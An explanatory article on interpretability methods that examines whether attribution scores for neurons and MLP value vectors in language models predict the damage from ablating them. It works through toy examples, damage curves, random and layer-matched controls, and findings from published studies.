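# Do attribution scores predict damage? Testing rankings of neurons and value vectors by ablation

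## Internal units, attribution scores and ablation

Interpretability researchers try to work out which internal parts of a neural network produce a given output. An attribution score estimates how much one such part contributes to a prediction or a skill. Ablation means overwriting the part's activation, or its weights, with an uninformative value such as zero, and measuring how much worse the network performs. The ablation test uses this measurement to check a ranking of parts by attribution score. If the ranking is right, removing highly ranked parts should do a lot of damage, removing low-ranked parts should do little, and removing parts picked at random should usually do an amount in between.

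A *unit* is any part of a language model that one can both score and switch off, such as a neuron, an attention head or a single row of a weight matrix. The effect of removing a unit depends on how the model adds up the contributions of its units to produce an answer.

### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In the small version of GPT-2, a 2019 model that researchers still experiment on, the list has 768 numbers. A series of layers then updates each vector. Each layer contains several attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and one MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward layer), which works on each token's vector separately. Each attention head and MLP computes a new vector of the same length and adds it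 to the token's current vector.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called this running total the residual stream. At any depth it equals the token's original vector plus everything that the earlier layers have added:

$$x_{\text{final}} = x_0 + \sum \text{(attention head outputs)} + \sum \text{(MLP outputs)}$$

The model's last step multiplies this total by a matrix to get a number for each possible next token. Multiplication distributes over a sum, so one can split the result into a separate contribution from each head and each MLP, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) does. But transformers rescale the total before they use it, and the scale depends on the whole total, so the split is exact only if one holds the scale fixed.

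The sum makes it natural to ask what one term adds and to delete a term. The main difficulty is that later layers compute their own terms from the running total, so deleting an early term also changes the later ones.

### Value vectors and the knowledge they may hold

One can break an MLP's output down further. Leaving out a constant bias term that some models include, it is

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = f(x \cdot k_i)$$

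Here $x$ is the MLP's input vector, $n$ is the number of neurons in the layer, and $f$ is a simple nonlinear function. Training gives each neuron $i$ a key $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$, which then stay the same for every input. The more closely $x$ matches $k_i$, the larger the neuron's activation $m_i$. The neuron adds $v_i$, scaled by $m_i$, to the residual stream.

A toy MLP has three neurons, whose value vectors are (1, 0), (0, 2) and (−1, 1). If an input gives them activations of 3, 0.5 and 0, the layer outputs (3, 0) + (0, 1) + (0, 0) = (3, 1). Setting the first neuron's activation to zero leaves (0, 1). Doing the same to the third neuron changes nothing on this input, though it might on another.

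Real layers are much wider. Small GPT-2 has 3,072 neurons in each of 12 layers, for a total of 36,864 value vectors. Llama-7B has 11,008 in each of 32 layers, for a total of 352,256. Llama's MLPs use three weight matrices where GPT-2's use two. Hong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Rise of Parameter Specialization for Knowledge Storage in Large Language Models* that the first two of the three together produce the activations, so the sum keeps the same form.

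The terms "key" and "value" come from a comparison with a lookup table. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and collected the 25 training passages that activated each one most. Human annotators found at least one recurring pattern for every key, such as passages ending in the same word or passages about television shows. The team then turned each value vector into a ranking of next tokens and checked whether its top token matched the word that actually followed the key's strongest passage. The two almost never matched in the lower ten layers, but the match rate rose to about 3.5% in the upper layers, compared with 0.0004% for a random guess.

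In a follow-up, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) found value vectors whose top tokens share a theme. The top tokens of one GPT-2 vector include "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda". Annotators linked about 37% of the top tokens of GPT-2's value vectors to a concept, compared with 16% for random vectors.

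This leads easily to the claim that MLPs store facts. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a simple picture of how this could work. A neuron that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge has a strong output weight towards "in San Francisco", so mentioning the bridge brings up the city. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) called MLP neurons that appear to express a particular fact "knowledge neurons". Hong and colleagues treat each value vector as a basic unit of stored knowledge, and their procedure for switching some of them off is called "knowledge vectors masking".

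The term "knowledge vector" is stronger than the evidence supports. In the 16-layer model that Geva, Schuster and colleagues studied, a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token was not the top token of any single value vector in it. Predictions usually combine contributions from many vectors. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of model editing, also reports the objection that MLP neurons can show interpretable patterns without storing knowledge in any ordinary sense. One purpose of an ablation test is to check whether a "knowledge vector" holds the knowledge in question.

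The term "knowledge vector" has a second meaning. In *LoKI* (Wang, Ping and colleagues, 2025), it is the row of weights that produces one coordinate of the MLP's output. This row combines contributions from every neuron in the layer, whereas a value vector carries one neuron's contribution to every coordinate. Both can be scored and ablated, but ablating them removes different sets of weights.

### Scoring a unit and removing it

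An attribution score is a number given to a unit relative to some target, such as the right answer to a question or performance on a whole set of texts. Of the many scoring methods, some use the size of a unit's weights or activation, some use what its value vector adds to the answer's score, and some use gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change in the unit. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) describes the usual routine of computing the scores, taking the top $k$ neurons, and intervening on them.

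The intervention replaces the unit's activation with another value. Zero ablation uses zero, and mean ablation uses the unit's average activation over a body of text. Activation patching uses the unit's activation on a contrasting input and measures how the output changes. In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, copying one MLP output from a run on another prompt changes the model's prediction from "Italy" to "France". *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the reverse procedure, which copies an activation from the original run into a run on an altered input to see whether it restores the original behaviour.

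The term "ablation" is used loosely. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) counts patching as a kind of ablation, "counterfactual ablation", and prefers it because replacing activations with zeros or averages can push a network into states that never occur in normal use.

Ablation can also act on weights. Setting a value vector to zero has the same effect as setting its neuron's activation to zero, because both remove the term $m_i v_i$ from the sum. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) zeroes whole weight rows in both attention layers and MLPs, which produces an ordinary model file that runs without special code.

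Whatever the method, the damage from ablating a set of units $S$ is a difference between two measurements:

$$\text{damage}(S) = \text{performance of the intact model} - \text{performance with } S \text{ ablated}$$

For a measure on which lower is better, one swaps the two terms.

### Logits, probabilities and perplexity

The model's last step gives each candidate token a number called a logit. An operation called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Yu and Ananiadou, 2023) gives an example with a vocabulary of four tokens, where logits of 1, 2, 3 and 4 become probabilities of 0.03, 0.09, 0.24 and 0.64.

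Suppose the fourth token is correct and some unit had added 2 to its logit. Removing that contribution changes the logits from 1, 2, 3 and 4 to 1, 2, 3 and 2, and the correct token's probability falls from 0.64 to 0.20. Now suppose the unit had added 2 to all four logits. Without it they would be −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the probabilities would not change, because they depend only on the differences between logits. Researchers therefore often track a logit difference, such as the correct token's logit minus that of a plausible wrong one. In the first case, the difference between the fourth token's logit and the third's goes from 1 to −1, so the third token becomes more likely than the fourth.

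Log probability is the natural logarithm of the probability. It is zero when the probability is one and falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. In the example, it drops from −0.44 to −1.63. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) notes that the difference between two tokens' logits equals the difference between their log probabilities. This is one reason the two measures appear together.

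When results are averaged over many prompts, the mean probability can't be calculated from the mean log probability, or vice versa. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 on one prompt and 0.01 on another, the mean probability is about 0.46. The mean log probability is −2.36, which corresponds to a probability of only 0.09, because very low probabilities have large negative logarithms that pull the mean down. When Yu and Ananiadou zeroed the ten MLP neurons that their score ranked highest for each prompt in Llama-7B, the mean probability of the correct token fell from 21.5% to 9.2% and the mean log probability fell from −2.24 to −3.91.

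The standard measure for running text is perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of the average loss, where the loss on each token is the negative log of the probability the model gave it. Lower perplexity is better. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing evenly among four options at each step. An average loss of 2 gives a perplexity of about 7.4, an example used in *Sampling via Gaussian Mixture Approximations* (2025). *PALS* (2026), a paper on compressing models, reports a perplexity of 5.33 for the intact LLaMA-2-7B on WikiText-2, a common test set drawn from Wikipedia.

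Perplexity has no upper limit. A model that spread its guesses evenly over GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would have a perplexity of 50,257, and a broken model can have a far higher one if it puts almost all of its probability on wrong tokens. Eswar and colleagues recorded a perplexity above eight million for an 8-billion-parameter Llama after zeroing the 30% of its weight rows ranked highest by one score. Other studies measure damage by accuracy on test questions or the rate of some behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests.

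### Does a score say what removal would do?

Most attribution scores are computed from runs in which every unit stays in place, or from gradients that approximate the effects of small changes. Removing a unit is a large change, and later layers will respond to it. A score can therefore correctly describe what a unit adds to the residual stream and still be a poor predictor of the damage from removing it.

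Researchers rely on attribution scores to predict damage because ablating everything would take too long. Yu and Ananiadou tested Llama-7B on 3,141 sentences; ablating each of its MLP neurons separately on each sentence would take about 1.1 billion runs. Those runs would still miss the joint effects that units can have. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, note that finding the groups that matter would mean ablating all possible combinations, a problem for which no efficient exact method is known. Any errors in the scores therefore carry over into the several kinds of work that use them.

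Model editing depends on which neurons rank highest. Dai and colleagues changed the weights of high-scoring neurons to update or erase a fact, and *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) traces a line of editing methods to the view of MLPs as key-value stores. If the highest-ranked neurons are the wrong ones, the edit may leave the fact unchanged and harm something else.

Pruning shrinks a model by deleting its lowest-scoring parts, so the serious error is a low score for a part the model needs. *PALS* scores each weight by its size times the average activation that feeds it, then removes the lowest-scoring weights without retraining the model afterwards. In its main test, it removes half of all the weights.

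Explanations of model behaviour are vulnerable to the same problem, because saying that a neuron matters for an answer is a causal claim. Sajjad and colleagues warn that many methods can find a concept in a neuron's activations without showing that the neuron affects the model's performance.

Eswar and colleagues argue that errors of this kind tend to go unnoticed. A model pruned with a poor ranking can still reach its perplexity target after some recovery training, and an edit meant to make a model refuse harmful requests can work on the prompts used to build it but generalise unsafely to new ones. They propose testing the ranking directly by removing the units ranked as dispensable and measuring the damage before any retraining can repair it.

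## The ranking test and what it assumes

The damage $D(S)$ from ablating a set $S$ of units is the resulting fall in performance. The ranking test compares $D$ for the units that an attribution score ranks highest with $D$ for equally large sets of the lowest-ranked units and of units picked at random.

A model with four units is small enough to check by hand. Its output is

$$y = 3a + b + \max(c, d)$$

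On the input of interest, the activations are $a = 1$, $b = 1$, $c = 2$ and $d = 1.9$, so $y = 3 + 1 + 2 = 6$. A higher $y$ counts as better performance, and ablating a unit sets its activation to zero. Only the larger of $c$ and $d$ reaches the output, so the two units are near-duplicates.

One common score multiplies a unit's activation by its gradient. The gradients of $a$, $b$ and $c$ are 3, 1 and 1. The gradient of $d$ is 0, since a slight change in $d$ leaves the maximum at 2. The scores for $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are 3, 1, 2 and 0. Zeroing each unit alone lowers the output by 3, 1, 0.1 and 0. The score for $c$ is far too high, because zeroing $c$ only lowers the maximum from 2 to 1.9.

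### Damage curves and rank correlation

Let $T_k$ be the $k$ units with the highest scores and $B_k$ the $k$ units with the lowest. The most-important-first curve plots $D(T_k)$ as $k$ grows, and the least-important-first curve plots $D(B_k)$. The gap between them is

$$G(k) = D(T_k) - D(B_k)$$

If the ranking is good, the first curve rises early and the second stays low until late. In the example, ranking units by score gives the removal order $a, c, b, d$ from the top and $d, b, c, a$ from the bottom. The last column below gives the average damage over all sets of units of each size.

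| Units removed | Most important first | Least important first | Gap | Average set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1.03 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 1 | 2.1 | 2.37 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 3 | 1.1 | 4.03 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The ranking passes the test because removing the two top-scored units causes damage of 3.1, removing the two lowest-scored causes damage of 1, and removing an average pair causes an amount in between. Yet removing $a$ and $b$ causes damage of 4, so the top-scored pair is not the most damaging one.

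Researchers also compare the scores with the damage from removing each unit alone, using Spearman's rank correlation. If $\delta_i$ is the difference between unit $i$'s place in the two orders and $n$ is the number of units, then, when there are no ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum \delta_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

Here only $b$ and $c change places, so $\rho = 1 - 12/60 = 0.8$, which is high given that the score overstates the damage from one of the four units by a factor of twenty. The correlation also ignores joint effects. A score that matched the single-unit damages exactly would have a correlation of 1 and would still be very low for $c$ and $d$, although removing both causes damage of 2, twice as much as removing $b$. In a layer with thousands of neurons, most of which cause almost no damage when removed alone, the correlation depends largely on how the score orders units whose damages are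 barely distinguishable.

The test began with images. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015), Bach and colleagues flipped the pixels of handwritten digits in order of score and tracked the classifier's prediction. Flipping the pixels of a 3 that counted against an 8 could make the classifier label the image an 8. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015), Samek, Binder and colleagues extended the procedure to photographs, replacing small patches with random colours, starting with the most relevant patch. In an appendix, they also replaced patches in the reverse order and measured the area between the two curves.

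Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, stated the same hypothesis for neurons: ablating the most important ones should damage the model more than ablating the least important. They trained several translation models on the same task and scored a neuron highly if its activations correlated strongly with those of at least one neuron in another of the models. Zeroing the top 50 neurons, 2.5% of the total, lowered BLEU, a standard 0-to-100 measure of translation quality, by 15 to 20 points, while zeroing the bottom 50 lowered it by half a point.

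### Random and layer-matched controls

A random control measures the damage from ablating a randomly chosen set of the same size. In the example, ablating each of the six possible pairs causes damage of 4, 3.1, 3, 2, 1.1 and 1. The top-scored pair, at 3.1, is above the average of 2.37, but a single random draw would do more damage one time in six, so the comparison needs several draws and their spread as well as their average.

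Real scores sometimes do worse than this control. On one set of scene photographs, Samek and colleagues found that altering patches in order of gradient size did less damage than altering them in random order.

A layer-matched control is a random set with the same number of units in each layer as the set under test. Suppose $a$ and $c$ make up layer 1 of the toy model, and $b$ and $d$ make up layer 2. The top-scored pair is then all of layer 1. A layer-matched control must also take two units from layer 1, so it is the same pair, and the score does no better than the control. Any score that favoured layer 1 would have done equally well. Eswar and colleagues use this control on weight rows because a score might find the right layers while the rows within them are interchangeable.

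If the parts are ranked at random, the expected gap between the two curves is zero. Reversing a random order gives another equally likely order, so the curves have the same average. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022) show in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* that this holds however strongly the parts interact.

A single curve has no such fixed reference point. If effects simply added, the average damage from random removal would rise in a straight line from none to full, which in this example means 1.5, 3 and 4.5 after one, two and three removals. The true averages are 1.03, 2.37 and 4.03. The top-scored pair's damage of 3.1 is therefore barely above the straight line but considerably above the actual average for random pairs.

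The check also has to be independent of the score. If the score is itself the damage from removing each unit alone, it correlates perfectly with single-unit damage by construction. Sajjad and colleagues pass on the advice to evaluate a ranking with a method that differs in principle from the one that produced it.

### Necessity and sufficiency

A set of units $S$ is necessary to the extent that the damage from removing it, $D(S)$, is large. It is sufficient to the extent that keeping only those units preserves the output, so that removing all the others causes little damage.

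Sufficiency and necessity differ in the example. Keeping only $a$, $b$ and $c$ leaves $y$ at 6, so that set is fully sufficient, but $c$ is hardly necessary, since removing it lowers $y$ by 0.1. Removing $a$ and $b$ lowers $y$ by 4, more than removing any other pair, but that pair is not sufficient, because keeping only $a$ and $b$ leaves $y$ at 4.

Keeping only the top $k$ of $n$ units is the same as removing the bottom $n - k$, so the least-important-first curve is also a sufficiency curve when read from its right-hand end. Removing $b$ and $d$ lowers the output from 6 to 5, so the two top-scored units produce 5 on their own.

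Dalvi and colleagues ran a test of this kind on a classifier that labelled English words by part of speech, using the activations of a translation model. Its accuracy was 93.5% with all the neurons. When they kept only the top 10% of neurons and set the rest to zero, accuracy fell to 69.8%. When they kept only the bottom 10%, it fell to 15.8%.

Activation patching can test whether activations are necessary for a behaviour and whether they are sufficient, but neither result implies the other. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call the two tests noising and denoising. Noising tests necessity by copying activations from an altered prompt into a normal run to find which ones break the behaviour. Denoising tests sufficiency by copying activations from the normal run into a run on the altered prompt to find which ones restore it.

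Their illustration uses logic gates. If a unit C is active only when A and B both are, noising either A or B breaks the output, while denoising only one of them restores nothing. If C is active when either A or B is, denoising either one restores the output, but noising only one doesn't break it. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) adds that a search that tests inputs one by one can find only one of an AND gate's two inputs, and its appendix works through the denoising case. The search restores the first input and, because the output doesn't change, marks that input as irrelevant and leaves it restored. Restoring the second input then switches the output on, so the search reports only the second input.

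Sufficiency under patching is also a weaker property than sufficiency under ablation. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds to the combination by making "Prize" more likely. Restoring the neuron's activation is enough to restore the answer, because that activation comes from a run in which the head had already copied "Nobel". Ablating everything except the neuron would leave it with no input to respond to.

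Eswar and colleagues give "sufficient" yet another meaning. A set of rows is sufficient if zeroing it produces the intended effect, such as making a model start refusing harmful requests. They don't claim that the rows are necessary, since other sets can produce the same effect.

### Why a test of the top alone is weaker

Removing units in rank order mostly tests the end of the ranking where removal starts, as *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) points out for pixels. Pruning depends on the low end, so the relevant test is to remove the lowest-ranked units first.

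In the toy model, an alternative score could give $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ values of 3, 0, 2 and 1. This ranks $b$ below $d$, although removing $b$ causes damage of 1. From the top, both scores remove $a$ and then $c$, with identical damage. The third removal is $b$ under the original score, which brings the total damage to 4.1, and $d$ under the alternative, which brings it to 5. The alternative therefore does better on a test that removes only from the top. From the bottom, the first removal causes damage of 1 under the alternative and none under the original. Summed over all steps, the gap between top-first and bottom-first damage is 6.2 for the original and 6.1 for the alternative, so the original does slightly better on a test that uses both ends.

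Heavy damage from removing the top-ranked components is weak evidence by itself that a ranking is right, because removing enough of any components breaks a network. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) cites experiments in which random scores did about as well as real attribution methods when the highest-scoring pixels were removed first, so its own benchmark removes the lowest-scoring pixels first. In the audit by Eswar and colleagues, zeroing either the 30% of rows with the highest average activation or the 30% with the lowest wrecked an 8-billion-parameter Llama.

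Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, calculated how far a ranking can beat random removal from each end. They track the probability that an image classifier assigns to its original answer, averaged over the whole course of removal. Suppose random removal gives an average of $r$. Removal from the top can lower this by at most $r$, if the probability drops to zero at once, and removal from the bottom can raise it by at most $1 - r$, if the probability stays at one. If the removal method is so harsh that $r$ is near zero, removal from the top gives almost the same result for a perfect ranking as for a random one. The maximum gap between the top and bottom averages is $r + (1 - r) = 1$ for any removal method.

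Blücher and colleagues compared a handful of attribution methods under 40 set-ups, which varied the replacement for the missing patches, the number of patches and the classifier. Across the set-ups, removing the top-ranked patches first put the methods in 17 different orders, and removing the bottom-ranked patches first put them in 23. Using the gap between the two results produced only 7 orders, and the remaining disagreements were between neighbouring or low-ranked methods. A ranking that changes with the replacement colour is hard to trust, so this consistency favours the gap, although a consistent ranking can still be wrong.

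### From a passed test to a claim about importance

Suppose that a score's top units hurt more than random ones and its bottom units hurt less. To conclude that the score measures importance for some behaviour, one needs at least five premises:

1. The removal matches what the score estimates.
2. The performance measure has room to move.
3. The damage comes from lost function and not from an unnatural state of the network.
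4. The effects of different units roughly add.
5. The damage is specific to the behaviour.

**Matching the removal to the score.** Gradient times activation estimates the effect of setting a unit to zero. Suppose we instead replace each activation with its average over ordinary inputs, which is 0.9 for $a$ and 0 for $b$. Removing $a$ now does only 0.3 of damage, while removing $b$ still does 1. The scores of 3 and 1 are exactly right for zeroing but rank the two units in the wrong order for mean ablation. If the ranking failed this test, the fault would lie in the mismatch between the score and the removal method. Multiplying the gradient by the difference between the activation and its replacement gives 0.3 and 1, which restores the correct order. If a ranking passes a test with a mismatched removal, it predicts the damage from that removal, which may be all that the user needs, but the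 result doesn't confirm the estimate that the score was meant to give.

Patching makes the mismatch easy to miss. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of swapping activations between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". The swap affects the parts of the model that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but not the parts that represent that the answer should be a country, since both prompts call for a country. Such a part could deserve a high score for the answer "Germany" and still show no damage when patched.

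**Sensitivity of the metric.** Suppose we measure the toy model by accuracy and count the answer as correct whenever $y$ is above 2.5. Removing the top pair leaves 2.9 and removing the bottom pair leaves 5. Both answers are correct, so the ranking fails a test that it passes when we measure $y$ itself. If we raise the threshold to 5.95, removing $c$ alone leaves 5.9, which is wrong, so $c$ appears to matter as much as $a$. A ranking may therefore fail because real damage left $y$ above the threshold, or pass because removing one tiny contribution pushed $y$ below it.

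Probabilities have a milder version of the problem. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. They suggest computing several measures and trust the logit difference most when the measures disagree.

**Lost function or an unnatural state.** Ablation can put a network into a state that never occurred in training, and performance may fall for that reason alone. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, call this shift a major concern for removal tests that do not retrain the model. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) likewise attributes the decay in pixel tests to both lost information and unfamiliar input. Suppose that $b$ is close to 1 on every normal input, and that some later part of the toy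 model malfunctions when $b$ is 0, adding 4 to the damage. The damage from zeroing $b$ would then be 5, more than from zeroing $a$, and the ranking would fail even though it correctly gives what $b$ contributes. Conversely, a score could pass by picking out the units whose removal disturbs the network most, whatever those units normally do.

The part-of-speech classifier gives some idea of how large this effect can be. When Dalvi and colleagues retrained it on the top 10% of neurons alone, accuracy rose from 69.8% to 89.1%, and on the bottom 10% alone, it rose from 15.8% to 80.6%. The difference between top and bottom shrank from 54 points to 8.5, so most of the original difference arose because the classifier had lost its usual inputs, not because the low-ranked neurons lacked information. However, retraining tests something different, because the new classifier can learn to use neurons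 that the old one ignored.

The choice of replacement can also make removal too gentle. Using the same scores, Samek and colleagues found that blurring the most relevant patches of a photograph barely affected the classifier, while replacing them with random colours produced a much larger gap between the curves. A failed test with blurring would therefore have been weak evidence against the scores.

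Eswar and colleagues reply that the gap deals with most of this problem. Both curves involve the same kind of removal and the same number of rows, so any general shock should cancel in the subtraction. They add that random removal produces a gap near zero or below it. Their reply works if the shock is the same at both ends of the ranking, but it may not be. A score that multiplies by activation tends to rank units with large activations higher, and zeroing a large activation disturbs the network more than zeroing a small one. Random removal can't detect this difference because random sets mix large and small activations.

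If effects add, removing a unit does the same damage whatever else is missing. Hama and colleagues show that ranking the parts by their individual effects then gives the best possible order. If effects interact, there may be no order that is best at every step. In the toy model, the most damaging pair is $a$ and $b$, with a damage of 4, but the most damaging trio is $a$, $c$ and $d$, with a damage of 5, which leaves out $b$.

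A more complex score does not always help. The Shapley value averages a unit's effect over every possible order of removing the units. For $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, the values are 3, 1, 1.05 and 0.95, which puts $c$ ahead of $b$, as the gradient score does. Hama and colleagues prove that ranking by Shapley value does not always give the best result on the test, although it does for models such as logistic regression, whose output is an increasing function of a sum.

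Part of the problem is that each unit gets only one score. To match every removal of $c$ and $d$, their scores would have to be 0.1 and 0 but also add up to 2. This is impossible, and the errors over the three removals always total at least 1.9. In *Sum-of-Parts*, You, Qu and colleagues (2023) prove a general result of this kind for input features that act through products. They compute the smallest total error that single-feature scores can achieve over all subsets, and it grows roughly exponentially with the number of features. Scores for suitably chosen groups of features can reduce the error to zero.

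When effects are not additive, a pass shows only that ablating the chosen sets does more damage than ablating average sets, and this applies to the toy ranking too. A ranking may fail because the score reflects a unit's real contribution, but another unit can replace that contribution.

**Specificity.** Suppose that $y$ measures knowledge of capital cities, and that the same model has a second output, $z = 6a$, which measures grammar. Removing $a$ halves $y$ and reduces $z$ to zero, while removing $b$ reduces $y$ by a sixth and doesn't change $z$. The ranking correctly places $a$ above $b$ for damage to answers about capitals, but $b$ is more specific to capitals. If we measure only $y$, passing the ranking test doesn't show whether a unit carries the knowledge or is one the model needs for everything.

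The mismatch can also make a ranking fail undeservedly, when the score concerns one skill but the test measures general performance. Dalvi and colleagues found that ablating the neurons ranked most useful for identifying parts of speech damaged translation less than ablating those ranked most similar across models. That result is evidence against using the part-of-speech ranking to predict damage to translation, but it doesn't show whether the ranking found the right neurons for parts of speech.

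## Scores based on what a unit encodes or how large it is

Dalvi and colleagues ranked neurons by how well their activations revealed a word's part of speech, without using the translations. Scores of this kind measure what one can read from a unit, while related scores measure only the size of its weights. Either kind of score predicts damage only if the rest of the model depends more on the units that score highly.

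A neuron can encode a property without affecting the model's output. An MLP neuron adds $m_i v_i$ to the residual stream. Suppose that $m_i$ is 1 when the text is in French and 0 otherwise, but that adding $v_i$ has no effect on later layers. One could identify French text perfectly from $m_i$, yet deleting the neuron would not change the output.

Conversely, neurons can score zero even when they jointly determine the correct class. *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory* (Amjad, Liu and Geiger, 2018) describes two on-off neurons in a network that sorts inputs into two classes. The correct class depends on whether exactly one of the two neurons is on, but each neuron is on equally often for both classes. Both neurons score zero because neither activation alone gives any information about the class.

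### Class selectivity

A unit in an image classifier is class-selective if it responds mainly to one class. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured this as

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation on the class it responds to most, and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average over all other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 on cats and 0.1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.8.

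Morcos and colleagues zeroed units one at a time and compared the rise in test loss with each unit's selectivity. In a small network for handwritten digits, the Spearman correlation was 0.095. In an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of the negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. The researchers suggested that highly selective units might even harm performance.

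Average accuracy can change little even when accuracy on one class falls sharply. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) removed a unit that responded to beds from a network that sorts scenes into 365 categories. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. A 23-point loss in one of 365 categories lowers the average by 0.06 points.

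Zhou and colleagues confirmed that a unit's selectivity is a poor predictor of overall damage, but found that it correlates with the largest drop in accuracy for any one class. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, put this correlation at about −0.22. The sign is negative because a drop counts as a negative change in accuracy, so ablating a more selective unit tends to do more damage to the class it affects most. The correlation is weak, and although some highly selective units were critical for a class, many were unimportant.

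Selectivity was more useful for predicting which category removing a unit would damage most. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each unit's selectivity for all 365 categories, then tested it on newly trained copies of the network. It picked the right category 38% of the time, compared with 0.3% for a random guess.

### Removing many units at once

Amjad and colleagues objected to removing units one at a time. Most networks have more neurons than they need, so removing one often has almost no effect, whatever that neuron does. They removed neurons cumulatively instead, in order of several scores. One was the mutual information between a neuron's activation and the class:

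$$I(T;Y) = H(T) - H(T \mid Y)$$

Here $T$ is whether the neuron is on or off, $Y$ is the class, and $H$ measures uncertainty in bits. With two equally common classes, the mutual information is 1 bit if the neuron is on for exactly the images of one class. It is 0 if the neuron is on for half the images of each class, although the activation varies just as much because the neuron is on for half of all images in both cases.

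When Amjad and colleagues ranked all the neurons of a digit classifier together, removing those with the lowest mutual information did more damage than removing neurons at random. The lowest-scoring neurons were mostly in the first layer, where neurons detect general features that carry little information about the class by themselves but that the second layer depends on. At first, the result seemed to support Morcos and colleagues, who had also tried mutual information and found it no better than selectivity.

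Ranking each layer's neurons separately generally reversed the result. Removing high-scoring neurons then did more damage than random removal, and removing low-scoring ones did less. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group reverses when the groups are pooled, and a layer-matched control guards against it.

However, the relationship was weak in networks with sigmoid activations and in networks trained with batch normalisation, a method that rescales activations during training. The convolutional networks that Morcos and colleagues studied used batch normalisation, which may help explain why they found no relationship even within the later layers. Redundancy was another limit. In the fourth layer of a CIFAR-10 network, Amjad and colleagues had to remove about 250 of the 500 neurons before the network lost all ability to classify, yet 100 of those 250 were enough for full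 accuracy. All 250 can carry information about the class even though most of them are unnecessary for full accuracy.

What a unit is selective for also matters. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) cites an experiment by Ukita in which removing units selective for edge orientation hurt accuracy more than removing less orientation-selective units. In early layers, a class-based score undervalues general features such as edges.

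Ablating a trained network can't show whether it needed to develop selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos therefore penalised class selectivity during training. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that networks did not need to learn selectivity, and that in some cases learning it made them worse. This result doesn't settle whether selectivity predicts damage in a network that has already learned it.

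In language models, the damage from ablating a single neuron can be impossible to measure reliably. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) scored neurons by ablation on two separate halves of a set of texts. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.06 in one setting and −0.37 in another, so they were essentially noise. Ablating neurons in groups of 100 lowered performance in 45 of 50 groups, but the individual effects added up to a negative number in every group. A low correlation between a score and single-neuron damage may therefore not be evidence against the score.

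Selectivity predicts damage better when researchers remove groups of neurons and measure the matching behaviour. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) looked for MLP neurons that distinguish two senses of a word, such as "bank" for money and "bank" of a river. They scored each neuron by the difference between its average activations for the two senses, divided by the typical spread of its activations. They then replaced the selective neurons' activations with averages, and did the same to an equal number of other neurons in each layer as a control. In models of up to 345 million parameters, ablating the selective neurons changed the output distribution three to five times as much as ablating the controls. In models of 12 to 13 billion parameters, the ratio was only 1.2 to 2.1.

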